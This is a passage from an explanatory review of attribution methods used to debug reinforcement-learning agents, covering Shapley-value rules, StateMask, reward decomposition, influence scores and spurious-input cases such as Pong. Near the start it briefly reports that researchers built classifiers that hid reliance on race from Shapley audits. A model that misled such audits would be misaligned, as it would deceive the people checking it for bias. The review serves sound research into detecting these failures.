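The marginal rule also has a drawback. It can combine input values that never occur together. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots two correlated inputs and shows that many of the combinations lie well outside the training data, so the model has to extrapolate. Taufiq and colleagues built a family of classifiers that behaved alike on realistic inputs but differently elsewhere. All had a test accuracy of at least 99.5%, but their marginal Shapley values differed drastically. The team also reports that earlier researchers used this weakness to hide bias, by building classifiers that relied solely on a sensitive attribute, such as race, for realistic inputs but behaved differently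 on unrealistic ones. The resulting Shapley values gave the sensitive attribute no credit.

A drawback of the conditional rule is that it can credit an input the model doesn't use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with health survey data from 25,535 people. Its linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict whether a person would die within five years. The marginal rule gave body mass index no credit, but the conditional rule gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model used. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that such credit can help to expose a proxy, as in redlining, where a neighborhood stands in for race.

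Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. They tested the marginal and conditional rules on a model of loan defaults by setting each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, starting with those that had the most credit. The predicted risk fell much faster in the marginal rule's order. In a simulation of a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional rule identified more of the 40. A developer who wants to know which inputs a policy uses is asking about the model, as in the loan test. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also describes the marginal rule as useful for debugging, because it can show which of two correlated inputs a model depends on.

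The objection about impossible states is also weaker when the aim is to find a spurious input. A target on the left with an arrow pointing right is rare but possible, and it is the situation in which relying on the arrow causes a wrong turn. The objection is stronger in a game like Mastermind, where a player guesses a hidden code and receives clues. Mixing the guesses from one game with the clues from another can produce a board that no code is consistent with, and the agent's behavior on such a board is irrelevant to how it plays real games. A developer who uses the marginal rule should therefore check the combinations it creates.

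Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which applies the marginal rule but discards unrealistic combinations. For the cart, the credits then depend on which combinations count as unrealistic. If all four are kept, the arrow policy's credits are again 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the target. If the two in which the arrow and target disagree are discarded, each input gets 0.25. In one experiment, Taufiq and colleagues excluded the rarest 1% of the data, which for the cart would discard only those two combinations.

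In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two rules agree only if the inputs are independent of one another. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the ones they make. Impossibility results, covered in a later section, also show that no method can have every desirable property.

### Behavior, outcomes and predictions

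Beechey and colleagues apply Shapley values to agents in a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). It separates three things that an input can influence, and each has its own v(C):

- **Behavior:** the probability of an action when the agent knows only the inputs in C.
- **Outcome:** the expected return if the agent acts on only those inputs whenever it is in the state in question, and on complete information everywhere else.
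- **Prediction:** an estimate of the expected return, made by the agent or an observer who knows only those inputs. The agent itself still acts on complete information.

In the main example, a vehicle follows road signs that give the direction and distance to its destination. The sign at the first junction reads "right, 10 miles", and the sign at the second reads "left, 2 miles". Each turn gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives a reward of 10. Both turns at the first junction lead to routes of equal length, but a wrong turn at the second ends the trip.

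| Explanation (credit for direction, distance) | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior: probability of the turn taken | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects which way the vehicle turns but not its return, which is 8 either way. At the second, a vehicle that had to guess would get 9 half the time and −1 otherwise, an average of 4. Knowing either the direction or the distance is enough to get 9, so each has a Shapley value of ½ [(9 − 4) + (9 − 9)] = 2.5. The baseline prediction is 8.5, the average return over the two junctions. The first sign lowers the prediction to 8 because the destination is still far away, and the second raises it to 9.

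Several earlier studies calculated Shapley values for an agent's value function, but these values explain only the function's predictions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, argues that they do not explain the agent's behavior or performance. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with tic-tac-toe between two perfect players. Every game is a draw, so the expected return is zero in every state, and no square gets any credit for the prediction. Yet when the agent must block a winning line, the outcome explanation gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks in that line.

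A prediction explanation would be equally unhelpful for the arrow-reading cart. Suppose an accurate critic sees both inputs and estimates a return of 1 when they agree and 0 when they disagree. The estimate is 0.99 when neither input or only one of them is known, and 1 when both are known and agree. Under the conditional rule, each input then gets ½ [(0.99 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99)] = 0.005, although the arrow determines every turn.

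### What SVERL's choice of rule means for spurious inputs

SVERL mainly uses the conditional rule and weights each state by how often the agent visits it. Beechey and colleagues show that this rule gives the best approximation of the policy, measured by mean squared error, that is possible from the inputs in C alone. They reject the marginal rule partly because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They also argue that giving unused inputs zero credit matters little in practice, since neural networks tend to use every available input to some degree. This second argument is not very convincing for debugging, because a developer mostly needs to tell heavy use from slight use, and the conditional rule can give a barely used input nearly as much credit as the one that decides the action.

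The road-sign example has this problem. Beechey and colleagues consider two vehicles, one that reads only the direction and one that can use either the direction or the distance. If we assume that each vehicle guesses when it lacks the information it needs, all the credit for the direction-only vehicle (0.5) goes to the direction, while the credit for the other vehicle is split equally between the two inputs. The conditional rule gives 0.25 to each input for both vehicles, because the direction and the distance always change together on this route. If the distance were spurious, we could not tell from this explanation whether the vehicle relied on it.

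Credit under the conditional rule is therefore evidence that an input helps predict the action, which is weaker than evidence that the policy used it. A low score doesn't show that the policy ignored an input, either. If the arrow were one of ten inputs that always agreed, each would get a credit of 0.05, whichever one the policy used. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values "do not reveal causal mechanisms", and they note that SVERL also works with the marginal rule. The marginal rule seems better for finding which inputs the policy used, provided that the combinations it creates are possible.

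### FastSVERL: learning the values instead of calculating them

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of inputs grows. There are 2ⁿ sets of n inputs, and evaluating v for each set means averaging over all the states. The largest version of Mastermind that Beechey and Şimşek study has 36 inputs and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, so a single explanation requires about 2 × 10²² terms. Their November 2025 paper *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* introduced FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the values.

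To explain behavior, one network learns v. It receives a state in which a special marker hides some of the inputs, and is trained to predict the probability that the policy gives to an action in the complete state. Different states can look the same once some inputs are hidden, so the network can't always be right. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the policy's probability over those states, which is the conditional rule's v(C). For the arrow policy, a network given only a target on the left would learn to output 0.99.

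Another network learns the credits, outputting a score for every input at once. Training pushes the scores of the inputs in each set C to add up to v(C) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, and samples sets in proportion to their weight in the Shapley formula. A final correction spreads any remaining error equally over the inputs so that the total satisfies efficiency. In the cart example, this network would learn 0.5 for the arrow and 0.49 for the target. These sum to 0.99, exceeding the required 0.5 by 0.49, so the correction subtracts 0.245 from each. This leaves 0.255 and 0.245, the exact Shapley values.

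Outcome explanations need another network to estimate the return for every combination of a state to explain and a set of known inputs. Without it, each combination would be a separate reinforcement learning problem.

### Accuracy and cost

Beechey and Şimşek could check accuracy only in small environments where exact values are available. In a version of Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, the networks for outcome explanations all reached a mean squared error below 0.01. Networks that learned from another network's estimates were less accurate than those that learned from exact values, because errors accumulated. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. For a probability, that is ten times the gap between the arrow's credit and the target's under the conditional rule, so even an error below this limit could reverse their order.

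In versions of Mastermind with 24 to 36 inputs, the network that learns v for behavior needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates, and the one that learns the credits needed another 0.7 to 0.8 million. These numbers hardly changed as the game grew. However, they only measure how long training took to settle down, and nobody can calculate the exact values for games of this size to check whether the answers were accurate. A small loss for the credit network shows only that it agrees with the network that learned v. In a grid environment, Beechey and Şimşek found that the number of updates needed to reach a fixed loss rose roughly as a power of the number of states but depended little on the number of inputs.

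None of these environments uses images. Beechey and Şimşek say that continuous states would be harder, because an agent's stored experience covers them only sparsely.

### Old data and changing policies

FastSVERL needs a sample of states that reflects how often the current policy visits each one. If collecting new data is impractical, it can use off-policy data, which was recorded while the agent followed other policies. It weights each record by the current policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the probability under the policy that took it. For example, a record whose action had a probability of 0.3 then and 0.9 now gets a weight of 3. This correction is only approximate because the weights compare the policies' action probabilities rather than how often they visit each state.

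In the small Mastermind game, weighting reduced the error, but not to the level reached with fresh data. In a small grid world, raw weights gave worse results than no weights. Weights rescaled to sum to one within each training batch gave the best results of the off-policy options. Limiting extreme weights made the estimates less accurate.

Developers may also want explanations while the agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside an agent and varied how many updates the networks received for each update to the agent. With one or two, the error rose sharply when the agent's play suddenly improved. Using 10 or 50 kept the error relatively low throughout but took much more computation.

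They also found a way to skip the network that learns v. Each time training needs a value of v, the program picks one stored state that matches the known inputs and uses the policy's action probability there. Individual values are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time for behavior explanations and matched the accuracy of using exact values of v. It saved little time for outcome explanations, where estimating returns takes most of the time. In a large environment, a stored state that matches many known inputs may be hard to find.

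The marginal rule avoids that search. A program can copy the missing inputs from any stored state and run the policy on the result, so *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes marginal values as much simpler to estimate.

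## Finding why an agent took a wrong action

When an agent loses a game, the developer may have thousands of steps to look through, and a local attribution explains only one of them. The step that caused the loss can also come well before the loss itself, as when an agent turns into a dead end and a ghost catches it ten moves later. A diagnosis therefore takes four steps:

1. Find the step at which the agent lost the reward.
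2. Name a better action, and check it by replaying the game from that step in a simulator.
3. Attribute the difference between the two actions' values to parts of the input.
4. Run further tests to sort the cause into one of the four kinds below.

| Cause | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Not seeing an object | The ghost is off the screen, or the network does not register it | Changing the ghost changes none of the agent's outputs, wherever the ghost is |
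| Misreading an object | The network responds to a dangerous ghost as if it were edible | The ghost affects the action values the way an edible ghost does |
| Valuing an object wrongly | The network registers the danger but underestimates it | The ghost lowers the action's value, but replays show a much larger loss |
| Wrong teaching | Training gave no penalty for being caught | The fault is in the rewards or the training records |

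Each cause needs a different fix. An agent that cannot see the ghost may need memory or a wider view, while more training under a faulty reward could make the behavior worse. One cause can also produce another. If ghosts never reduce the agent's reward, training does little to teach the network to detect them.

### Finding the decisive step

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, find the steps that matter by learning which ones do not. They train a second network, the mask network, alongside a fixed agent. At each step it either lets the agent's action through or replaces it with a different action chosen at random. Training pushes it to replace many actions while minimizing

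|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected total reward. The steps at which the mask network leaves the agent alone are the decisive ones. In Pong, the agent can move at random while the ball travels away from it, but not when the ball is about to reach its paddle.

StateMask needs a simulator and the agent's actions, but not its weights or value estimates. To compare it with three earlier methods, Cheng and colleagues forced the agent to act at random during the stretch of play that each method ranked as most critical. Random actions changed the reward most during the stretches StateMask chose, in all the games tested. When they attacked a Pong agent at 10% of its steps, its win rate fell by 85 percentage points if StateMask chose the steps, compared with 63 points for EDGE, an earlier method that fits a statistical model to recorded games.

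A decisive step can be correct, as when the agent returns a difficult ball. To find mistakes, a developer can replay each decisive step from lost games with other actions.

A later version of StateMask, introduced in *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), could miss the agent's worst mistakes. It simplifies training by having the mask network maximize the masked agent's reward, plus a bonus for every action it replaces. This cut training time by an average of 16.8%, but it assumes that a random action is never better, on average, than following the agent's policy. That assumption fails when the agent makes a bad enough mistake. For example, suppose the agent picks an action that earns 0 when either of two others would earn 1. Replacing that action raises the reward, so the mask network learns to replace it, and the step counts as unimportant. StateMask's original objective should flag the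 step because it penalizes increases in reward as well as decreases. The StateMask paper reports that maximizing reward alone gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents. However, even the original objective can miss steps whose good and bad effects cancel out within a game.

A developer who knows the decisive steps can try to fix the agent by having it practice from them. In the StateMask experiments, this raised win rates by only 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points in the four games for which the main results give figures. The RICE experiments found that practicing only from critical states could do harm, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A driving agent's score fell from 10.3 to 7.6, while ordinary further training would have raised it to 13.4. Mixing critical states with normal starting states and adding a bonus for exploring raised the score to 17.0. The same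 method with randomly chosen states reached only 11.7, so identifying the right states helped. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the choice of states made almost no difference (3,664 against 3,649).

Other methods find decisive steps without a mask network. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes LazyMDP, which gives the agent an extra "lazy" action that hands control to a default policy. States where the agent chooses its own action instead count as important. The survey notes that methods based on recorded games, such as EDGE, are limited in assessing states the recordings don't cover. *MAGIC-MASK* extends StateMask to several agents that share information about masked states, and lists the amount of computation it needs and its limited exploration among the original's weaknesses.

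### Comparing the action taken with a better one

An attribution for the chosen action alone doesn't explain why the agent preferred that action to another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and show Pac-Man maps that give very high scores to food and ghosts far from the agent. A bright pellet on such a map doesn't establish that the agent is going to eat it, though a viewer may read it that way. Their alternative method finds the action that each part of the input supports most strongly, then takes a vote among the parts near the agent. VisionMask, described earlier, draws a separate map for each action, but comparing two of these maps doesn't show how much a region contributed to the agent's preference for one action over the other.

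A more direct approach is to attribute the gap between the two values:

G(s) = Q(s, action taken) − Q(s, better action)

w_i = G(s) − G(s with input i replaced)

A positive w_i means input i pushed the agent towards the action it took. Anything that raises both values equally, such as a high score on the display, cancels out.

Suppose an agent in a maze game goes left, where a ghost catches it, and replays show that going right would have been better. The agent preferred left by 0.8. A program replaces the ghost with empty corridor and, in a separate test, replaces the pellets on the left with empty corridor.

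| Frame | Preference for left over right | Score of the replaced input |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | |
| Ghost replaced | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pellets replaced | −0.5 | 1.3 |

The agent went left because of the pellets, in the sense that it would have gone right without them. The ghost made left the wrong choice but had no effect on the agent's preference. The developer can locate the fault from this, but the ghost's attribution of zero still has several possible explanations.

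The network may not detect the ghost, or may confuse it with the background. It is less likely to have confused it with an edible ghost, because an edible ghost on the left should favor moving left, so replacing it would have narrowed the gap. The network may also detect the danger but predict the same loss for both actions. If replacing the ghost raised the two values from 5.0 and 4.2 to 7.0 and 6.2, the gap would still be 0.8, even though the ghost was lowering each action's value by 2 points. The developer should therefore check the separate values as well as the gap.

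The ghost might also matter only when the pellets are absent. Suppose replacing both changes the preference to 0.2. Without the pellets, the ghost then lowers the preference from 0.2 to −0.5, so the agent does avoid it when there is nothing to eat. Shapley values take this kind of interaction into account. Finally, the replacement may have failed, since a ghost erased from the latest frame can remain in earlier frames or in the agent's memory.

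Even if the ghost has no effect in any of these tests, the attribution cannot show whether the agent had too little practice with ghosts or learned from a reward that didn't depend on them. The developer has to look at the training to find out.

### Three failing Atari agents

Greydanus and colleagues used their blur maps in this way on three games in which their agents never reached human level.

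- **MsPacman:** Several partly trained agents did not track the ghosts or even the Pac-Man icon. Eating dots changes the look of a corridor, and the agents seemed to use those changes to work out where they were.
- **Frostbite:** The player has to leap between moving platforms. The agent attended to the goal at the top of the screen when it should have attended to the platform it was about to land on.
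- **Enduro:** The agent focused on the distant mountains, presumably to steer by, and ignored a car that it needed to avoid.

The MsPacman maps suggested that the agent was not seeing the ghosts, so the researchers examined the game's rewards. They found that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it. It had to work out that being caught was bad from the points it failed to earn afterwards, which may explain why it had never learned to see the ghosts.

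This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The paper reports no retraining with a penalty for being caught, and leaves using such findings to guide agents for future work. Being caught earns zero reward, but it can also lose the player the chance to earn more points. That loss may be hard to learn from, because a player with lives left can keep scoring and because the agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a point earned 300 steps later counted for only about 0.05 (0.99^300).

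Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) later added a penalty for a different purpose. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, they needed Pac-Man agents with different strategies, so they gave one a reward of −100 whenever a ghost caught it. They describe this agent as fearing ghosts more strongly than the others did, since the others learned to fear them only through lost future rewards. A proper test of the MsPacman diagnosis would be to train pairs of agents that differ only in the penalty, then compare how often ghosts catch them and how strongly they respond to ghosts.

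### Tracing CoinRun failures to internal features

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went further by changing the network to test their interpretation. Their CoinRun agent failed about 1 level in 200. It received one 64 × 64 image at a time and had no memory.

Instead of scoring pixels, they scored the activity in a hidden layer that detects objects. They used integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from no activity to the actual activity:

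attribution = A × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

Here A is the layer's activity, F is the part of the network that turns this activity into a state value, and the multiplication is element by element. This formula reduces the problem of gradients being zero where a response has leveled off. The scores add up to the state value minus F(0). The researchers then grouped the layer's channels into a few features, most of which matched a kind of object, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

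"Understanding RL Vision" examines selected failures step by step. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, so the agent drifted too far right and hit the saw when it reappeared. In another, the platform on which the agent meant to land moved out of view. Both failures happened because the agent couldn't remember an object it could no longer see. In a third, the agent pressed down to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. Unlucky random choices from the policy often contributed.

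Hilton and colleagues also looked for objects the network had misidentified, by searching for steps that turned out unusually well or badly compared with the agent's estimates. In one frame, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Each error lasted a single step and did not affect the agent's behavior.

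To check that the features did what they appeared to do, the researchers edited the network so that later layers could no longer receive a given feature. If v is the feature's direction in the layer's activity, the edit multiplies the activity by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which removes the part of the activity that lies along v and leaves the rest. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels.

| Network | Killed by buzzsaw | Killed by enemy moving left | Killed by enemy moving right |
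|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly increased collisions with the intended object. Collisions with enemies moving right may have risen because enemies can change direction. These results are much stronger evidence than a convincing attribution map, because the researchers predicted what would go wrong and then observed it.

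However, removing the feature only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It raised the share of levels in which the agent hit one from 0.37% to 12.76%, but when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, the share rose to 32.20%. Removing the feature therefore produced only about 39% of the increase that invisibility did, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The edits also tested only the features, not the explanations of individual failures. Replaying the level with the hidden buzzsaw, but without the enemy that hid it, could test the explanation of that failure.

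A negative score also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent treats an object as dangerous. If coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a level, a network that should add 2% for reaching the end could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The method depended on varied training levels. Two researchers rated an average of 84% of features as interpretable in agents trained on 100,000 levels, but 20% in agents trained on 100. They call their ratings subjective and noisy.

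### Attributing a choice to parts of the reward

An input attribution can show that the ghost had no effect on the choice, but not what the agent expected to gain or lose. Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed for explaining agents in 2019, splits the reward into named types and trains the agent to estimate a separate action value for each. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives their formula for comparing two actions, the reward difference explanation:

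Δ(s, a₁, a₂) = Q⃗(s, a₁) − Q⃗(s, a₂)

The arrow marks a list of values, one per reward type, which add up to the ordinary action value. In the maze example, the preference of 0.8 for going left might consist of +1.1 for pellets, +0.2 for power pills and −0.5 for ghosts. In that case, the agent expected to lose more to ghosts on the left, but expected the food to make up for it. A shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the pellets alone are enough, because 1.1 is greater than 0.5.

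Using the two kinds of attribution together can distinguish causes that neither can distinguish alone. If replacing the ghost changes the estimated loss to ghosts, the network responds to the ghost, and a developer can compare the estimate with the loss in replays. If the estimate doesn't change, the network probably doesn't detect the ghost or misidentifies it. If the reward has no term for being caught, the developer will notice when listing the reward types, before drawing any map. Saulières lists six works that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation.

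The main drawback is that designers normally have to divide the reward into meaningful parts before training. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the idea by learning masks that connect parts of the reward with parts of the image. In MsPacman, one mask highlighted ghosts, another energy pills and another dots.

### Attributing an action to training records

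If the fault lies in the training, the developer needs to know which experiences led the agent to act as it did. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies this for PPO, a widely used training algorithm that alternates between collecting experience and updating the policy. Tracing influence over all of training is very hard, because each experience changes the policy and therefore what the agent experiences later. The paper instead examines one round of collection and updating at a time, when the set of experiences is fixed.

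Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and an estimate of the action's advantage. Its influence score is the sum, over the updates that used it, of

∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, record)

where θ stands for the network's weights, L is the training objective that PPO maximizes and f is the behavior to explain. To explain why an agent came to choose action a in state s, f is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the action's probability. If the two gradients are (1, 2) and (0.5, 0.5), the score is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, and a positive score means that training on the record made the action more likely. With a different f, the same calculation shows which records helped or hurt the agent's return.

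The most harmful records typically had inaccurate advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake, some poor actions had large positive estimates and some good actions had negative ones. Repeated simulations from the same states confirmed that many estimates had the wrong sign. An agent can evidently learn the wrong behavior even when the reward is correct, so checking only the reward can miss the problem.

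The most influential records also changed during training. Hu and colleagues followed a driving agent as it learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had seemed to work well or other actions had seemed to work badly, almost regardless of the situation. Later, they were records of similar situations, with a car close in front. Near the end of training, most influence scores were close to zero and largely noise.

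The researchers then tested the scores by removing harmful records before each update. Across six environments, agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match standard training, while removing records at random made the results worse than standard training. These results come from the best of several filtering rates, so a developer who had to choose the rate in advance might gain less. The researchers also used the method while training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text. Filtering removed about half the records and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

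These experiments show that the scores help improve training as a whole, but not that they can explain a single wrong action. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation. A high score for a record does not establish that the agent would have acted differently without that experience, since it might have learned the same thing from other records. The method also works only if the developer kept the records and the network's state from the relevant round.

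### Do these aids help people find faults?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward decomposition, which they displayed as bars showing the expected reward of each type. They divided 124 people into four groups, who watched an agent play a strategy game with the maps, the bars, both or neither. People who saw both described how the agent made decisions significantly better than those who saw neither. Huber and colleagues, describing this study, report a significant benefit from the bars but only a marginal one from the maps (p = 0.086). Neither Anderson and colleagues nor Iyer and colleagues found that maps clearly helped people predict an agent's next action.

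Huber and colleagues compared the effect of choosing which moments people see with the effect of showing them relevance maps. Their 133 participants watched short videos of three Pac-Man agents: one trained on the normal score, one rewarded only for power pills, and the one penalized for being caught. Some videos showed random moments, and others showed varied moments at which the agent's best action had a much higher value than its second best. Half the participants in each group also saw relevance maps. All participants described each agent's strategy, picked the objects that mattered most to it, and chose which of two agents they would want to play for them.

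| Measure | Random moments | Random moments with maps | Important moments | Important moments with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking the objects that mattered | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Share of correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Showing participants important moments significantly improved their choice of objects, both with maps (p = 0.00003) and without them (p = 0.008), and their choice between agents when there were no maps (p = 0.014). Adding maps had no significant effect on either task. The results closest to significance were a small gain in choosing between agents after watching random moments (p = 0.062) and an improvement in written descriptions after watching important ones (p = 0.088). When participants with maps explained their answers about strategy, fewer than a third of the explanations mentioned the maps, and one participant wrote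 that the highlighting "didn't seem to help much".

This supports putting effort into finding the right step before drawing a map of it. But most of the participants were not AI specialists, and their task was to understand strategies, not to find the cause of a particular error. The participants with advanced AI experience seemed to choose between agents better with maps, but there were only 17 of them and the researchers did not test the difference.

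The StateMask survey is weaker evidence about fault-finding. Cheng and colleagues asked 41 people which of several methods picked the critical steps that best matched their intuition. StateMask won 71% of the votes for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one. When an agent fails for an unexpected reason, the explanation that best matches people's intuition may well be wrong.

Research on after-action review for AI (AAR/AI) tests fault-finding more directly. It adapts a military debriefing method in which people go through what should have happened, what did happen and why. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues asked people who knew the type of game to find an agent's faults with or without this procedure. Those who followed it found significantly more faults and identified them more precisely. On average, they were almost six times as likely to find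 any particular fault. The study varied the review procedure, so it supports examining decisions systematically but does not show that any one kind of attribution is better than another.

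## Finding a spurious input behind a successful agent

When an agent succeeds by relying on a spurious input, its score is high and its actions look sensible, so the developer has no wrong action to explain, unlike after a lost game. The developer has to search instead for an input that should not be influencing the agent. Attribution maps have revealed such inputs in some agents, but in others they have made a faulty policy look sound.

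### Hint pixels planted in Atari games

Greydanus and colleagues tested their blur maps on a spurious input they had created. In three Atari games, they added one "hint pixel" per possible action to the top of each frame and lit the pixel for the action to which a strong expert agent gave the highest probability. They then trained agents to predict the expert's actions from these frames. They trained control agents the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels, so these agents could learn only from the game itself.

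The researchers stopped training after 3 million frames, when every agent scored at or above the human baseline. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games.

The researchers had planted the hint, so they knew roughly what an accurate map should show. This makes the result better evidence than a map that merely looks plausible, but it doesn't establish how heavily the agents depended on the hint. In some frames, the hint-trained agents' maps also highlighted the ball. Randomizing the hint pixels after training would have measured the agents' dependence on the hint, but the paper reports no such test.

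Greydanus and colleagues also surveyed 31 students. The students watched a hint-trained agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and answered questions after each viewing.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% (11 people) | 58.1% (18 people) |
| Hint-trained agent | 48.4% (15 people) | 25.8% (8 people) |
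| Can't tell | 16.1% (5 people) | 16.1% (5 people) |

The same people watched the same videos twice, first without the maps and then with them. No group watched twice without maps, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the maps and how much from seeing the videos again.

Better evidence comes from the question about the main thing the hint-trained agent used. After the first viewing, 21 of the 31 students (67.7%) picked the ball, so at most 10 can have picked the hint pixels. After the second, 21 picked the hint pixels, and a second look alone seems unlikely to explain such a large change. Still, about a third of the students missed the hint even with the maps. The survey also didn't include a pair of sound agents, so it can't show how often maps lead people to suspect a sound agent.

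### Pong agents that followed their opponent

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down on the right of the screen to return a ball, and the game controls a paddle on the left. Delfosse and colleagues made attribution maps for agents that play from pixels, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looked sensible, since a player needs to know where the ball is and can use the opponent's position to aim away from it.

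The researchers found the problem in a different agent, which they had designed so people could follow its decisions. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and calculates relations such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and they then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. In the Pong state they examined, the tree chose its action by comparing the heights of the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

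This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle towards the ball's height, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide to the ball's height.

To check this, they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The decision-tree agents fell to about the level of random play, and so did the pixel-based agents, even though their maps had seemed to show that they were relying on the right things.

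Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, describe a test that keeps the opponent in view. Their program overwrites the opponent's position in the game's memory so that this "lazy" opponent stays still after hitting the ball until the agent returns it. A game ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. Agents trained on the ordinary game averaged 16.0 in it but −12.6 against the lazy opponent, a loss of about 21 to 8. Random play scored −20.1. Agents trained against the lazy opponent reached 18.1, so agents can learn the altered game. The few people who tried both versions did about equally well in each (−13.7 and −12.2).

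Neuwirth and Riley (2021) had already suspected this problem in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, although Delfosse and colleagues describe it as previously unknown. They built a version of Pong with two computer opponents. One always followed the ball, while the other followed it only when it was approaching and moved at random when it was heading for the agent. Agents trained against the first opponent often beat it after about 6,000 training iterations, but they did no better than random actions against the second opponent or a person. Neuwirth and Riley suggested that these agents were using the opponent's paddle as an additional indicator of the ball's position. They also noted that a new opponent creates situations the agent never encountered in training, which could explain part of the failure.

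### What the collapse proves about the pixel-based agents

The decision tree shows what one kind of agent compared. Nobody can read the pixel-based agents' networks in the same way, so the claim that they rely on a spurious input is based on their drop in score.

Hiding the opponent produces frames that never occurred in training. A network might play badly on them because it used the opponent to locate the ball, or because the missing object disrupts it in some other way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a drop in performance may only reflect poor adaptation. The lazy opponent is a better test in this respect because every object stays on the screen and looks the same. The main change is that the opponent's height no longer tracks the ball's, so the large drop in score is good evidence that the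 pixel-based agents relied on the link between the two heights.

It is not evidence that they ignored the ball. Suppose an agent estimates the ball's height as follows:

estimate = 0.75 × ball's height + 0.25 × opponent's height

If the opponent is 4 pixels from the ball's height in ordinary play, the agent's estimate of that height is off by only 1 pixel. If a lazy opponent stops 40 pixels away, the estimate is off by 10. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that centers it on the estimate will miss by about 2 pixels and lose the point, even though it relies mainly on the ball. Suppose an attribution method shifted each object by the same distance and squared the change in the estimate. The ball would score nine times as high as the opponent (0.75² / 0.25²), so the map would be accurate and look reassuring even though the agent fails against the lazy opponent.

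The difference between −12.6 and −20.1 doesn't prove that the agents used the ball, either. The lazy opponent stands where it last hit the ball, so an agent that followed only the opponent could still return nearly horizontal shots. An opponent that moves at random would remove this clue. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast and easily modified version of the Atari test games, includes both a random opponent and a lazy one.

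Delfosse and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the faithfulness and granularity of importance maps. The doubt about granularity seems better supported, because the maps may have correctly marked all three objects as important but did not show what the agents used the opponent for.

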